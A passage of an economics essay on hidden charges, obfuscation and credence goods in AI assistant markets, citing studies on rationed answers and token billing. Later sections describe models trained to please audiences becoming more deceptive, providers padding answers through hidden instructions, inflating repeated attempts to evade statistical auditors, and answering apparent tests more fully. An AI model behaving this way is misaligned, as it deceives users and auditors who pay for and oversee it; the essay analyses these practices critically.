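Hidden charges on a useful product can also go unexposed if a better product exists. Suppose a complete assistant is worth $12 to users, costs $7 to supply and sells for $7. Savvy users choose it and gain $5. Naive users choose a free assistant that seems to give them $7 of value for nothing, but they pay $16 in charges later and end up $9 worse off. A provider that exposed these charges would send naive users to the complete assistant, where competition leaves no profit. It couldn't win them back with the free assistant, because even if it sold that assistant at its cost of $4, users would gain only $3. The better product therefore removes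 the reward for exposing the charges, and providers would keep quiet whether there were six of them or sixty.

Heidhues and colleagues apply this to mutual funds. They assume that most actively managed funds, whose managers pick stocks, serve investors worse than cheap index funds, a view many economists share but some dispute. The number of actively managed funds in the United States nevertheless grew from 426 in 1975, just before cheap index funds appeared, to 7,223 in 2012. They argue that naive investors overlook the annual management fees, and that hardly any fund company profits from pointing out the fees.

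A provider might still expose the practice if it could supply the better product for less than its rivals. If the complete assistant cost it $6 to supply and cost its rivals $7, it would make $1 on every user whom it taught to switch. Teaching them would pay if the provider's own share of the hidden charges, averaged over all users in the market, came to less than $1 per user, which means serving fewer than one in twelve of the free assistant's users. Vanguard, which specialises in index funds, has spent decades explaining their advantages to investors. But it earns thin margins and advertises little. In 1999 it managed $442 billion and spent $8 million on advertising.

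Firms may also put their research into the wrong things. In Heidhues and colleagues' model of innovation, a firm can gain from inventing a new hidden charge even if every rival copies it. Suppose six providers share the free market, there is no better product, and a provider could earn $3 by exposing the hidden charges. If each earned only $2 by keeping quiet, one of them would expose the charges. If an invention raised the charges from $16 to $28 at all six, each would earn $4 and keep quiet, so the inventor would want its rivals to copy it. A real improvement can have the opposite effect. Suppose three providers share the market and each earns $4 by keeping quiet. If one found a way, which the others could copy, to make the assistant worth $9, exposing the charges would earn $5 instead of $3. A provider would then expose them, ending everyone's hidden profits, so the firm would rather not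 make the improvement.

### From hidden prices to incomplete answers

AI providers publish their prices for extra usage, but subscribers can't see how much of it they will need, or how much of that need comes from getting answers in instalments. In theory, firms hide only some extras. Heidhues and colleagues prove that if buyers are unaware of an add-on they would gladly pay for, some firm will always tell them about it, because knowing about it makes the product more attractive. Usage credits that let a subscriber finish a large piece of work are an add-on of this kind, and providers do advertise them. The argument that firms will stay silent applies only to usage that the user wouldn't want to pay for, such as the extra exchanges needed when answers come in instalments.

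Unlike the free extras at the hotel, those needless exchanges also use computation. If they cost the provider $5 per naive user in the AI example, the profit on extra usage is $15 and the discount only $9. Savvy users then pay $11 for the plan plus $5 in effort, still less than the honest plan's $20. Shrouding survives, but it wastes more, leaving the average user $5 worse off, not counting the time lost. If the exchanges cost $12 or more, the discount would be too small to keep savvy users from switching to the honest plan. For rationing, P in the condition should therefore be the provider's gain from each naive user after costs, rather than what the user pays.

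A provider's gain from withholding help can be tiny compared with the user's loss. Suppose a car buyer chooses a car that is worth $500 less to her than the one a full answer would have led her to, while her extra visits bring the assistant 20 cents from advertisers. If 60 per cent of users are naive, the provider has only 12 cents per user to spend on a lower price or a larger allowance. A savvy user would do better with an honest rival if getting a full answer takes more than 12 cents' worth of effort. Rivals should therefore find it easiest to attack incomplete answers that do great harm for little revenue, if users can tell that anything is missing.

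Avoidance can take very little effort, however. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested a similar problem, in which assistants recommend sponsored products. Adding about thirty tokens of instruction to the user's request cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 in open-source models, and to zero in every OpenAI model tested. The paper concludes that teaching people about AI is the most powerful remedy it measured, since the instruction works only for users who know to write it. Gabaix and Laibson's reasoning implies that such an easy remedy also makes shrouding more stable. If avoiding the $20 charge took 50 cents' worth of effort instead of $5, shrouding would survive even if only 3 per cent of users were naive, because everyone who learned the trick would stay for the cheap plan.

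Savvy users don't always profit from others' mistakes when sellers hide quality instead of a price. *Inattentive consumers and product quality* models a market where some buyers look only at the price, so a firm can exploit them by selling a worthless product. With many sellers, about half cheat, firms keep positive profits, and attentive buyers are worse off too. Gamp and Krähmer (2018), in *Deception and Competition in Search Markets*, likewise find that deception hurts savvy buyers, who have to search longer for a good product. In their model, good products can disappear altogether as searching becomes easier. Being able to open a rival's website in seconds may therefore not protect users.

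Having many savvy buyers may not protect the naive ones either. In *Competitive pricing and quality disclosure to cursed consumers*, Ispano and Schwardmann (2016) study sellers who can choose whether to disclose their quality. They find that exploitation can arise when many buyers are savvy, whereas a large savvy majority ends it in the hotel example. It is therefore unclear whether better-informed AI users would protect the others.

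Some AI sellers do hide the quality of what they supply. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined companies that resell access to well-known models, and used the responses to identify which model was answering. One reseller charged the official price for OpenAI's GPT-5 but appeared to supply GLM-4-9B, a cheap open-source model. This is worse than rationing because it involves lying about the product, and it concerns resellers rather than the main providers. But it shows that an AI seller can charge for a much better service than it delivers, even when customers are buying access for their software.

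The hotel model also predicts that naive users pay for a discount that savvy ones enjoy. AI plans do lose money on heavy users, but those users aren't necessarily savvy and can simply have a lot of work to do. Light users or investors may cover the loss, and there is no direct evidence that people who buy credits they don't need are covering it.

### Whether free plans have reached the floor

Deception can yield lasting profit when a product's price can't fall below zero, as with ChatGPT's free tier, but only if the average user brings in more than the service costs. OpenAI's advertising probably doesn't cover the cost of its free tier yet, so unless paid upgrades make up the difference, the average free user produces no profit for competition to remove. That could change as advertising grows.

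Providers of free plans can also compete in ways other than price. In the model, the product is fixed, so a firm whose price has reached zero can only attract customers by being truthful about its charges. An AI provider can also offer free users a better model or more messages, and OpenAI gave them more messages in August. Providers pay for these improvements with money that the model would count as profit. Users can see the improvements, but the completeness of each answer doesn't change.

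Paid plans fit the first model better than the second. Their price, at $20 a month, is far above zero, so competition could still turn any hidden income into lower fees or larger allowances. A provider might stop cutting its price before it reached zero if users found a very low price suspicious. Heidhues and colleagues suggest this may have happened with some mortgages.

Heidhues and colleagues treat the lack of exposure in the fund industry as evidence that the product is bad, since in a crowded market some small firm would gain from explaining a good one. That conclusion would not follow for AI assistants, because the market has only a few leading providers and a rival that wanted to expose incomplete answers would first have to prove they were incomplete.

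### How quickly users learn

Many people use an assistant every day, while a hotel guest may face a particular charge only once a year. Assistant users therefore have far more chances to notice a shortfall in help, which can make honesty profitable for providers.

Suppose subscribers stay for 20 months and face the $20 extra every month. A savvy user avoids it each time with effort worth $5, or $100 in all. If naive users take three months to catch on, each pays $60 in extra charges. That brings in an average of $36 per subscriber, so the provider can cut its fees by that much. The $36 saving doesn't make up for $100 of effort, so savvy users prefer the honest plan. Shrouding would last only if naive users took at least nine months to learn, which would raise the average to $108. This calculation follows Gabaix and Laibson's extension of their model, in which naive buyers become savvy after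 paying a number of times.

Their extension assumes that avoiding the charge takes effort every time. If a subscriber could spend $5 once on an instruction that the assistant then always obeyed, shrouding would survive even if everyone learned within a month, because the provider would still earn $12 per subscriber in that time. But instructions don't always work, as with the teacher who couldn't stop ChatGPT's follow-up offers. A user whose instructions fail has more reason to leave than to become savvy.

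Real customers learn to avoid hidden charges, but they also forget. In *Learning in the Credit Card Market* (2013), Agarwal, Driscoll and colleagues analysed four million monthly credit card statements. Customers who had paid a fee one month paid 40 per cent less in fees the next, and monthly fees fell by 75 per cent over the first four years of an account. But each month customers lost about 10 per cent or more of what they had learned. Higher-income customers learned twice as fast as lower-income ones and forgot half as fast, so the people who can least afford hidden charges may go on paying them longest.

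A credit card fee appears on the statement with a name and an amount. A bill for AI credits shows that the user paid for extra usage, but not that two of the five exchanges were unnecessary. A car buyer who never hears of the three better cars gets no bill for the omission. People should therefore learn about teasers and surprise charges fairly soon through daily use, but they are very unlikely to discover silent omissions that way.

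Even where users learn about one practice, sellers can introduce another. Gabaix and Laibson describe a life cycle in which firms hide a new fee and set it high, then lower it as customers learn about it, while new customers and new kinds of fee keep the practice going. AI providers change their models and limits every few months, so what a user learned about one version may not hold for the next.

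### Rivals and users who do speak up

Anthropic did publicly attack a competitor's way of making money when it campaigned against advertisements in ChatGPT. This fits the exception that Vanguard illustrates, because Anthropic sells no advertisements and so gives up no advertising income by turning users against them. But users can see advertisements for themselves. Attacking incomplete answers, which are harder to notice, would be riskier for Anthropic because it earns more when metered users need extra exchanges.

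Exposing the practice could also backfire. Gabaix and Laibson assume that customers who learn about one firm's hidden charge will look for the same charge at every other firm. They note that customers may instead think of the charge only when dealing with the firm that mentioned it. Advertising an assistant as never holding back help could make users wonder, for the first time, whether that assistant does hold back.

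Providers sometimes compete by promising more complete help, without accusing anyone of rationing it. OpenAI promoted GPT-5.4 Thinking as needing "less back and forth", which suggests it expected at least some customers to care about needless exchanges. But a provider that secretly rations help can make the same claim as an honest one, and a new subscriber can't tell which is which.

Users, rather than a rival, exposed ChatGPT's teasers in March 2026. The curse of debiasing didn't stop them because they had no profits to protect. Some soon shared instructions for switching the teasers off, as one would expect of newly savvy customers who meant to stay. The model doesn't explain why OpenAI then changed ChatGPT for everyone, including those who had never noticed the teasers. A company that cared only about income from naive users would have kept the teasers for them, unless it feared that the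 complaints would spread or that annoyed users would leave.

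## Can more competitors make services harder to compare?

Users who can compare services for themselves don't need a rival to expose rationing. But providers can make their offers harder to understand or compare, a practice known as **obfuscation**, and in some economic models they do this more as the number of competitors grows. Sellers as a group gain when buyers struggle to compare, because cutting prices then wins fewer customers. That alone doesn't explain obfuscation, since any one seller might do better by being the clearest, so economists have looked for reasons why an individual seller would choose to confuse buyers.

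### Why a single provider gains from confusion

*Strategic price complexity in retail financial markets* (Carlin, 2009) models firms that sell the same product and choose both a price and how complicated to make it. Informed buyers find the cheapest firm, while confused ones pick a firm at random. The more complexity the firms add overall, the more buyers are confused. If a firm settled on one price, a rival would undercut it slightly, so each firm draws its price at random from a range.

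A firm with a low price wants informed buyers, who will probably all choose it, while a firm with a high price sells mostly to confused buyers and wants more of them. With n firms, each gets 1/n of the confused buyers, so adding complexity is profitable for a firm whenever its chance of being the cheapest is below 1/n.

More rivals make that more likely. Take a price lower than two thirds of those a rival might charge. Against one rival it is the lowest two times in three, so the firm prefers clarity. Against nine rivals it is the lowest less than 3 per cent of the time, while random choice brings the firm a tenth of the confused buyers, so it prefers confusion. If every complicated offer confuses the same number of extra buyers, this reasoning gives:

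chance that a firm chooses complexity = (1 ÷ n)^(1 ÷ (n − 1))

The chance is 50 per cent with two firms, 67 per cent with five and 77 per cent with ten.

*A More General Model of Price Complexity* (Chioveanu, 2018) shows that whether buyers end up worse off depends on how confusion accumulates. Buyers who have learned the jargon on one AI price list may find the next one easier, so each further complicated offer confuses fewer additional people. A firm that simplified its offer would then win back few informed buyers, and the industry's profits approach the highest possible level as the number of firms grows. If complicated offers instead wear buyers down, so that each one confuses more additional people than the last, a firm that simplifies wins back many. Profits then approach zero as the number of firms grows, even though almost every firm's offer is still complicated. Educating buyers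 lowers prices in both cases but doesn't make offers simpler.

*Price Complexity in Laboratory Markets* (Beckett, 2024) describes a US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau experiment in which people sold identical objects to one another. In some markets, sellers split the price into 16 parts that buyers had to add up. Going from two sellers to four in those markets raised the share of mistaken purchases from 14 to 28 per cent. But sellers also charged less, and the average price paid fell from 348 to 165 tokens (the experiment's currency) for an object that cost 100 to produce. With four sellers and simple prices, buyers paid an average of 126 tokens, so they still paid more when prices were complex.

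The laboratory sellers did use complex pricing to compete. According to Beckett's estimates, a seller facing a cheap rival would often earn more by charging a higher, more complicated price than by undercutting the rival. An earlier experiment, *Price complexity and buyer confusion in markets*, also found that sellers with higher prices chose complexity more often, but the evidence was weaker when the buyers were people rather than simulated.

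In Carlin's model, one firm's complexity confuses buyers throughout the market. Ellison and Wolitzky (2012), in *A search cost model of obfuscation*, found that firms can have a motive to make their prices slow to learn even when each firm can only waste its own visitors' time. Some buyers in their model see all prices without searching. The rest visit firms one at a time and find each extra minute more tiresome than the last. Each firm chooses a price and how long a visitor needs to learn it, and buyers discover that time only by visiting. Visitors could also spend the time learning about the product's quality, such as how complete an assistant's answers are.

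Suppose, with invented numbers, that the most expensive AI plan costs $24. A buyer who has just worked out what it offers expects to save $3 by studying another plan, but avoiding that effort is also worth $3 to her, so she buys. At $24.50, she would expect to save $3.50 and would keep looking. But if the provider also makes its plan slower to understand, she finishes more tired. Avoiding the effort of studying another plan is now worth $3.50 to her, so she pays the $24.50. The most expensive provider can keep gaining this way until it charges what a monopolist would, so that must be the top of the price range.

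In this model, firms obfuscate only because they have rivals, since a monopolist has no reason to waste its visitors' time. Better search tools don't lower prices in the model, because firms add enough delay to cancel the benefit. In a second version, buyers don't know how long comparing normally takes, so a slow first visit leads them to expect other visits to be slow too. Someone who has spent an evening working out one AI plan's limits might similarly assume that every plan is as hard to understand.

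### Judging a service by one sample

A service can also be hard to judge even if it is easy to try. Spiegler (2005), in *Competition over Agents with Boundedly Rational Expectations*, modelled firms whose service has many parts, such as a bank that charges many fees. Every part creates the same value, but the firm can split that value with the customer differently in each part. Buyers check one part at random, choose the firm that is most generous on that part, and then use the whole service.

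The same reasoning applies to three AI assistants that help with many kinds of task. Across tasks, the value that two of them give users is spread evenly from nothing to the full amount. If the third gives half the value on every task, a buyer who tries one task will find it better than both rivals only a quarter of the time. If it gives full value on half the tasks and nothing on the rest, it beats both rivals half the time. It gives the same value on average in both cases, but the uneven version attracts twice as many users and earns twice as much.

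In equilibrium, buyers receive half the value on average, however many firms compete. Adding firms only makes the service more uneven. With six firms, each gives full value on about 49 per cent of tasks and less than a tenth of that value on the others. When firms can also choose how much to spend on quality, having many firms leaves buyers worse off, because firms overspend on the parts of the service where they are generous.

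Results change if buyers know what they need. Someone who wants an assistant only for writing software will test it on software, so providers have to compete fully on that. Spiegler also points out that firms will be generous on anything every buyer checks and keep all the value on anything nobody checks. People who try an assistant for a week before paying have a larger sample than his buyers do, so the model best fits hasty choices.

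### Computer memory on a price-comparison site

Ellison and Ellison (2009), in *Search, Obfuscation, and Price Elasticities on the Internet*, studied a market where comparing prices was extremely easy. Dozens of small retailers sold computer memory through Pricewatch, a website that listed their offers from lowest to highest price. The study combined a year of Pricewatch price lists, starting in May 2000, with sales records from a retailer that ran two shops on the site.

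Sellers found many ways to look cheaper than they were. Some listed a memory module at $1 and added $40 for shipping at checkout. When Pricewatch limited the standard shipping fee to $11, one company gave orders with standard shipping low priority and warned they might take two weeks to arrive. Other sellers offered no warranty or charged 20 per cent for returns. On one site, customers who clicked on a cheap module reached a page with several upgrades already selected, which they had to remove one by one.

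Customers were very sensitive to the price on the list. For the cheapest modules in one category, a 1 per cent price rise would have cut sales by about a quarter. Falling from first to seventh place on the list reduced a shop's sales of those modules by 83 per cent. Sales of its medium-quality modules fell by 66 per cent and of its best ones by 51 per cent, although the list ranked only the cheapest. Customers evidently used the list to choose a shop and then looked for better modules there, without checking what other shops charged for them.

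With customers this sensitive to price, a standard pricing formula predicts a markup of only 3 to 6 per cent over cost. The retailer's average was about 12 per cent. Ellison and Ellison found evidence for two explanations: buyers didn't learn all the prices, and cutting the listed price attracted bargain hunters who rarely upgraded. When one of the shops was listed first for larger modules, 63 per cent of the larger modules it sold were of the lowest quality, compared with 35 per cent when it was listed tenth. This made price cuts less attractive to every seller.

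An AI provider that cut the price of its $20 plan might face the same problem, since the new subscribers might be the people least willing to buy extra usage. Metered plans also allow something like the retailers' tricks, because buyers can easily compare the price per token but not the number of tokens a task will take. Suppose, with invented figures, that one model costs $10 per million output tokens and uses 6,000 of them for a task, while another costs $20 per million and uses 2,000. The task costs 6 cents with the first model and 4 cents with the second, even though the first has the lower listed price. This can happen innocently, because models differ in how much they reason, but a provider could also pad its answers and still look cheap.

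### What makes AI plans hard to compare

AI plans would be confusing even if every provider wanted to be clear. A language model normally chooses each token partly at random, so the same question can produce a list of eight cars one day and five the next. Suppose one assistant gives the full list 80 per cent of the time and another 60 per cent. A buyer who tries each once will see the better one do better in only 32 per cent of cases, no difference in 56 per cent, and the worse one do better in 12 per cent. Assistants are also uneven across tasks, partly because some skills are easier to train than others. Spiegler's model suggests that providers have little reason to reduce this unevenness when buyers judge by one try.

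Providers can also have innocent reasons for changing usage caps, because demand and the supply of chips both fluctuate. Google bases its allowance on the computation each request uses, which follows its costs more closely than a message limit would. But subscribers can't count computation the way they can count messages, and they can't easily compare Google's allowance with the limits on a Claude plan. OpenAI's decision to stop stating Pro's allowance as a multiple of Plus's is harder to explain on technical grounds, unless the multiple had started to differ between tools.

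New models need new names, but there is no technical reason for those names to obscure which model is better. OpenAI has Luna and Sol, and Anthropic has Opus and Fable. Google's models go from Hydrogen through Argon to Carbon as the plans get more expensive, which doesn't match the order of the periodic table. Buyers can't tell from these names which Google model to compare with Sol. Most industries choose brand names this way, though, so the names are weak evidence that AI companies want to confuse buyers.

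Automatic routing, where the service decides which model answers, can save computing costs or prevent misuse. But someone testing an expensive plan may be judging a cheaper model without realising it. A provider could easily avoid this confusion by naming the model beside each answer, so not naming it would be more suspicious than the routing itself.

Benchmarks mostly test whether answers are correct, because a computer can often check that automatically. Completeness is much harder to score. If buyers rely on benchmark scores, providers will compete hard on correctness, but a model that names five suitable cars and omits three better ones may score no worse than if it had included them.

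### When models learn to win an audience

Competition might also make assistants misleading without any provider intending it. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, October 2025) reports an experiment in which two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, learned to please simulated audiences. A model wrote two versions of each sales pitch, election message or social media post about a news story, and 20 simulated people, played by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, chose between them. One training method taught the model to imitate the winning version. A second method also taught it to predict what the audience thought of both versions.

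Another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, then checked the messages for five kinds of fault, including false product claims and disinformation. Faults were more common after training in 18 of 20 comparisons, although the models were instructed to be truthful. In one example, a model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material.

The largest change was in Qwen's social media posts. After Qwen was trained with audience comments, its posts won 57.5 per cent of contests against the untrained model's posts, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent. The same training reduced disinformation in Llama's posts from 7.8 to 5.5 per cent. In sales, it raised Llama's win rate to about 56 per cent and its rate of false claims from 2.3 to 2.6 per cent. In their summary, El and Zou describe that last change as a 14 per cent rise, which is accurate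 but sounds larger, and pair it with a sales gain from the other training method.

Real people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the original model's in 56 per cent of 925 choices, so the gain in persuasiveness extended beyond the simulation. The increase in deception was less consistent. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, income and similar facts instead of by biography, false sales claims and populist rhetoric still increased, but election disinformation did not change on average.

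The experiment is limited evidence on whether more competitors make things worse, because El and Zou never varied the number of competitors. Training compared two messages from the same model, so a monopolist that trained its assistant to please users could get the same result. The audience also never bought the product or learned that a claim was false, so false claims couldn't damage a model's reputation. The experiment didn't test whether models withhold help, though its results make it somewhat more plausible that ChatGPT's teasers arose by accident.

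### Assistants that compare services

If people lack the time to compare plans, an AI assistant could do it for them. *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) cites a field experiment in which a shopping tool that showed full prices saved its users most of what they would have overpaid because of late-added fees. But sellers may respond once many customers have such tools. Huang and Xiao simulated this in a car-rental market, with language models playing the renters, their assistants and six sellers.

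The sellers advertised a daily rate below cost and made up the difference with two charges. Renters could avoid one by refuelling the car and the other by cancelling an optional extra online before a deadline. The simulated renters read the terms on 82 per cent of days but cancelled in time on only 36 per cent of rentals. An assistant with permission to cancel for them raised the share cancelled in time to 97 per cent. An assistant that could only give advice and reminders raised it to 93 per cent, because the renters followed its plan.

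Assistants that could act saved their users $13.70 a day when the sellers could not react. Once the sellers could adapt, they raised the daily rate by $4.40 and lowered the extra charges, and the saving fell to $8.70. About $3.70 of that came from assistants making sure that a booking was completed, which was unrelated to fees. Renters on their own sometimes ended up paying for taxis.

The logic of hidden charges implies that renters without an assistant should have paid for this. A simpler simulation with fixed rules predicted that they would pay $3.60 more a day. In the language-model market, sellers who dropped a fee dropped it for everyone, so the increase was about 40 cents, too small to distinguish from zero. This result depended on how the sellers behaved, and it might differ with human customers, who read contract terms far less often than the simulated renters did.

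Sellers could also respond by obstructing the assistants. When customers had to phone to cancel, assisted renters succeeded only 13 per cent of the time. AI providers could similarly block automated comparisons of their services, or give unusually full answers to questions that look like tests.

An assistant could easily read the terms of several AI plans, keep track of their caps and warn its user before they start spending paid credits. Comparing how complete the services' answers are would cost more, because the assistant would have to ask each service the same question several times. At a hypothetical 10 cents per answer, asking three services five times each would cost $1.50, which is worth paying for help choosing a car but not a haircut. A testing organisation could spread the cost over many users, but it would have to repeat the tests whenever a provider changed its model.

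The companies best placed to build such an assistant are the providers it would have to evaluate. ChatGPT might compare Claude and Gemini fairly, but OpenAI would have little reason to make it good at finding ChatGPT's omissions, and on a metered plan the company would earn money from every extra test. An independent company could build one on an open-weight model instead. If the assistant only adds an instruction to give complete answers, its user stays on the shrouding plan, as in the curse of debiasing. An assistant that sends the next question to a rival puts more pressure on the provider.

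## What if users cannot tell how much help they needed?

An assistant that compares AI services can find out what each one charges, but not easily how much computation a task required. Similarly, if a mechanic replaces a car's engine and the car then runs well, the owner still can't tell whether a small adjustment would have fixed it. Economists call such a service a **credence good**, meaning that buyers can't judge, even afterwards, how much of it they needed. Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term in 1973, with repairs as a typical example.

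*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) distinguishes three ways for a garage to cheat. It can do a cheap repair when the car needs an expensive one (undertreatment), do an expensive repair when a cheap one would be enough (overtreatment), or do a cheap repair and charge for an expensive one (overcharging). An AI service undertreats its users if it withholds part of an answer, overtreats them if it runs needless reasoning, and overcharges them if it bills for tokens its model never generated. A car owner notices undertreatment because the car still doesn't work, but an AI user may not notice that an answer is incomplete.

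Such cheating seems to be common in older trades. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a US Department of Transportation survey that estimated more than half of car repairs were unnecessary. They also cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family.

### When honest service pays

In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, a market for repairs works perfectly well under three conditions. Customers must value a working car equally and be equally likely to need the expensive repair. They must stay with the garage that examined the car, because a second examination elsewhere would cost too much. And they must either be able to check which repair the garage did (**verifiability**), for instance by asking for the replaced part, or have legal protection against an inadequate repair (**liability**).

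Customers who can verify which repair was done can tell from a garage's price list whether it has a reason to cheat. It has none if it adds the same amount to the cost of every repair. In a hypothetical AI example, brief reasoning costs a provider 2 cents and long reasoning costs 10 cents. If the provider charges 3 cents and 11 cents, it earns 1 cent either way and may as well use whichever the task needs. If it instead adds 25 per cent to its costs, it earns half a cent on brief reasoning and 2.5 cents on long reasoning, so it will choose long reasoning every time. In theory, customers see this and avoid the seller, so competition leads all sellers to add the same amount to the cost of each service.

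A price per token works like the 25 per cent markup, because profit grows with every token. A metered plan could instead charge a fixed fee for each request and supply the tokens at cost. Taxi fares partly work this way, since the fixed part of the fare rewards a driver for finding the next passenger rather than taking a longer route. But users would have to trust the provider's account of its costs, and a fee per request would reward the provider for spreading its help over more requests.

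A single price for all repairs works best for customers who can't verify which repair was done but can hold the garage liable if the problem isn't fixed. The garage pays for parts and labour, so an unnecessary repair reduces its profit, and it gains nothing by lying about which repair it did. A flat-fee AI plan has the single price but not the liability, so the provider can give less help than users need.

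AI services meet these conditions poorly. Users can't see most of the reasoning they pay for, and a subscription buys access to an AI model without guaranteeing that its answers will be good enough. In the economic model, when customers have neither kind of protection, every garage does the cheap repair and charges for the expensive one. Customers foresee this, and some stop buying repairs.

### A market for repairs in the laboratory

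Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, tested these predictions on 936 students. Groups of four sellers and four customers traded for 16 rounds. In each round, a customer had a problem equally likely to be minor or major, and a cure was worth 10 points (4 points were worth 1 euro). Only the seller learned which it was. A cheap treatment cost the seller 2 points and cured only minor problems, while an expensive one cost 6 points and cured both. Anyone who didn't trade received 1.6 points.

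The researchers ran 16 versions of this market. Some had liability, which forced sellers to provide a treatment that worked, and some had verifiability, which forced them to charge for the treatment they had actually given. Reputation meant customers could recognise sellers from earlier rounds, and competition meant they could compare four sellers' prices and choose one. The table shows the share of the possible gains from trade that each group achieved, where zero means people did no better than if nobody had traded.

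| | Neither reputation nor competition | Reputation | Competition | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 18% | 27% | 13% | 14% |
| Verifiability | 16% | 30% | 34% | 46% |
| Liability | 84% | 72% | 92% | 96% |
| Liability and verifiability | 81% | 71% | 88% | 93% |

Liability was the only feature that made a large difference by itself. Reputation alone and competition alone had effects small enough to be due to chance. Competition reduced the average price from 7.1 to 5.4 points, and more customers bought. But 73 per cent of the buyers with a major problem received the cheap treatment, compared with 53 per cent without competition. That increase could also be due to chance, but competition clearly didn't make sellers provide better treatment.

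When liability guaranteed the treatment, competition raised customers' average earnings from 2.1 to 4.6 points a round and reduced sellers' earnings from 3.4 to 1.2.

In theory, verifiability should have worked as well as liability, but it failed because sellers used equal markups only about 4 per cent of the time. The most common prices were 6 points for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one, which earned the seller 4 points on the cheap treatment and 2 on the expensive one. Many customers bought at these prices anyway. AI users would have to work out a provider's incentives from a list of token prices, and there is little reason to expect them to do it better.

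Without any protection for customers, 27 per cent of sellers gave the right treatment in all 16 rounds, at their own expense. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025), which studies AI systems in markets of this kind, notes that such honesty is one reason real markets often do better than theory predicts. Customers would lose this benefit if an AI provider set how much its model reasons by testing which level earned the most, unless its managers gave up the extra profit.

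The experiment probably overstates what liability could do for AI users. Sellers in the laboratory could not give an inadequate treatment, but *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* points out that courts enforce real liability imperfectly. The experiment may also overstate how well customers discipline sellers. Laboratory customers found out immediately when a treatment had failed, which many AI users do not. After a failed treatment, only 32 per cent of customers bought again in the next round, compared with 57 per cent after a successful one.

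### Computation chosen for profit

Providers can profit from needless computation even if users know exactly what they are getting. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two providers compete to answer a set of questions, such as diagnosing patients from their records. Each can run its model with low or high computation and charges 25 per cent more than its cost. The user values each percentage point of accuracy at $0.02.

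| | Accuracy | Value to user | Cost | Price | User's gain | Provider's profit | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger provider, low | 70% | $1.40 | $0.25 | $0.3125 | $1.0875 | $0.0625 | $1.15 |
| Stronger provider, high | 90% | $1.80 | $1.00 | $1.25 | $0.55 | $0.25 | $0.80 |
| Weaker provider, low | 50% | $1.00 | $0.50 | $0.625 | $0.375 | $0.125 | $0.50 |
| Weaker provider, high | 95% | $1.90 | $10.00 | $12.50 | −$10.60 | $2.50 | −$8.10 |

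The stronger provider quadruples its profit by switching from low to high computation. The extra 20 points of accuracy are worth 40 cents to the user but cost 75 cents to produce, so the total gain falls by 35 cents. The user's gain falls by about half.

A fully rational user still stays with the stronger provider, because a gain of 55 cents is better than the 37.5 cents the rival offers. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove more generally that if users always choose the best offer, the strongest provider uses as much computation as it can while still beating the best offer any rival could make. A better rival would therefore help the user. If one could offer a gain of 60 cents, the stronger provider would have to return to low computation, and the user would again gain almost $1.09.

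The example depends on the fixed markup. A provider free to set any price could keep computation low, charge just under $1.025, and earn about 77 cents instead of 25. The user would still prefer it to the rival. As Swan argued about light bulbs, a seller who can raise the price has no need to make the product worse. But AI providers publish one price per token for all kinds of task, so they can't easily raise it only for the tasks they are best at. They can, however, vary the amount of reasoning from task to task. Users who can set the level of reasoning themselves could also prevent the waste, if they knew that the low setting was the better deal.

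Artola Velasco and colleagues simulated such markets with real models to see how much computation they might waste. In one simulation, nine providers with small Llama and Qwen models competed to answer mathematics questions, and each could generate up to 64 answers to a question and return the best. The highest possible total gain was 1.19 times what the market achieved. The paper therefore calls such markets up to 19 per cent inefficient, meaning they lose up to 16 per cent of the possible gain. In a market of three reasoning models, the loss was about 0.6 per cent.

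The lower figure may be more relevant to the leading providers, because they mostly sell reasoning models. But the simulated market had only three small models, and the researchers assumed the 25 per cent markup and the value of a correct answer, so neither the lower nor the higher figure is an estimate of waste in the real market.

### How a provider could inflate a bill unseen

Users in these simulations knew how accurate each service was and what it charged, but a dishonest provider could hide what it was doing, most simply by misreporting how many tokens it used. Software can divide the same text into tokens in more than one way. "Wheelchair" might be one token or two ("wheel" and "chair"), and the user would see the same word. In 2025, Artola Velasco and three other researchers described how a provider could bill for a longer division than the one its model had used. In *The More It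 Says, the More You Pay* (2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues tried this method on four open-weight models and found that it raised billed tokens by 30 to 50 per cent. The method needs almost no extra computation.

Chen and colleagues focused on padding, where the model actually generates the extra text. A provider can cause padding with a single hidden instruction, such as "Validate the answer from multiple perspectives before producing the final response." The researchers tested five methods, including hidden instructions and retraining the model. All five made answers more than ten times as long on average, while accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. An AI judge rated 97 per cent of the answers as natural when the padding came from a hidden instruction, but only 25 per cent when it came from retraining.

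These results exaggerate how far padding could lengthen an ordinary conversation, because the questions were multiple choice and normal answers could be very short. In the most extreme case, padding made answers 720 times as long. Since the researchers cut off every answer at 4,096 tokens, the normal answers there must have averaged fewer than six tokens. A provider could hardly lengthen a full page of advice that much without the user noticing.

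A provider can also pad the bill by repeating work. Some services have a model solve a problem several times and return the most common answer, and the user pays for every attempt. To keep the cost down, the provider can commit to a stopping rule, such as stopping once two attempts agree. If the first two attempts both give answer A, the provider should stop. But it could instead make a third attempt, get answer B, and report the sequence as A, B, A. All three attempts are real, and the user cannot tell that the work could have ended after two.

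*Strategic Self-Consistency* (Qiu, Artola Velasco and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) showed that a provider could often repeat this trick. On a set of competition maths problems, the provider added an average of 70 to 101 attempts per problem, depending on the model. Half of the problems had five or fewer extra attempts, and a few with very large numbers account for most of the total. The trick works best on hard problems, where the model often gives different answers and a long search looks plausible.

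The provider in this study also evaded an auditor who saw the answer from every attempt and knew how likely the model was to give each one. The auditor used the most powerful kind of statistical test and would accuse an honest provider at most 10 per cent of the time. Qiu and colleagues conclude that even the best audit can't reliably detect the deception. But their auditor judged one response at a time, and they acknowledge that repeated overcharging may be harder to hide from an auditor who combines the evidence from many responses.

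### What tests of live services have found

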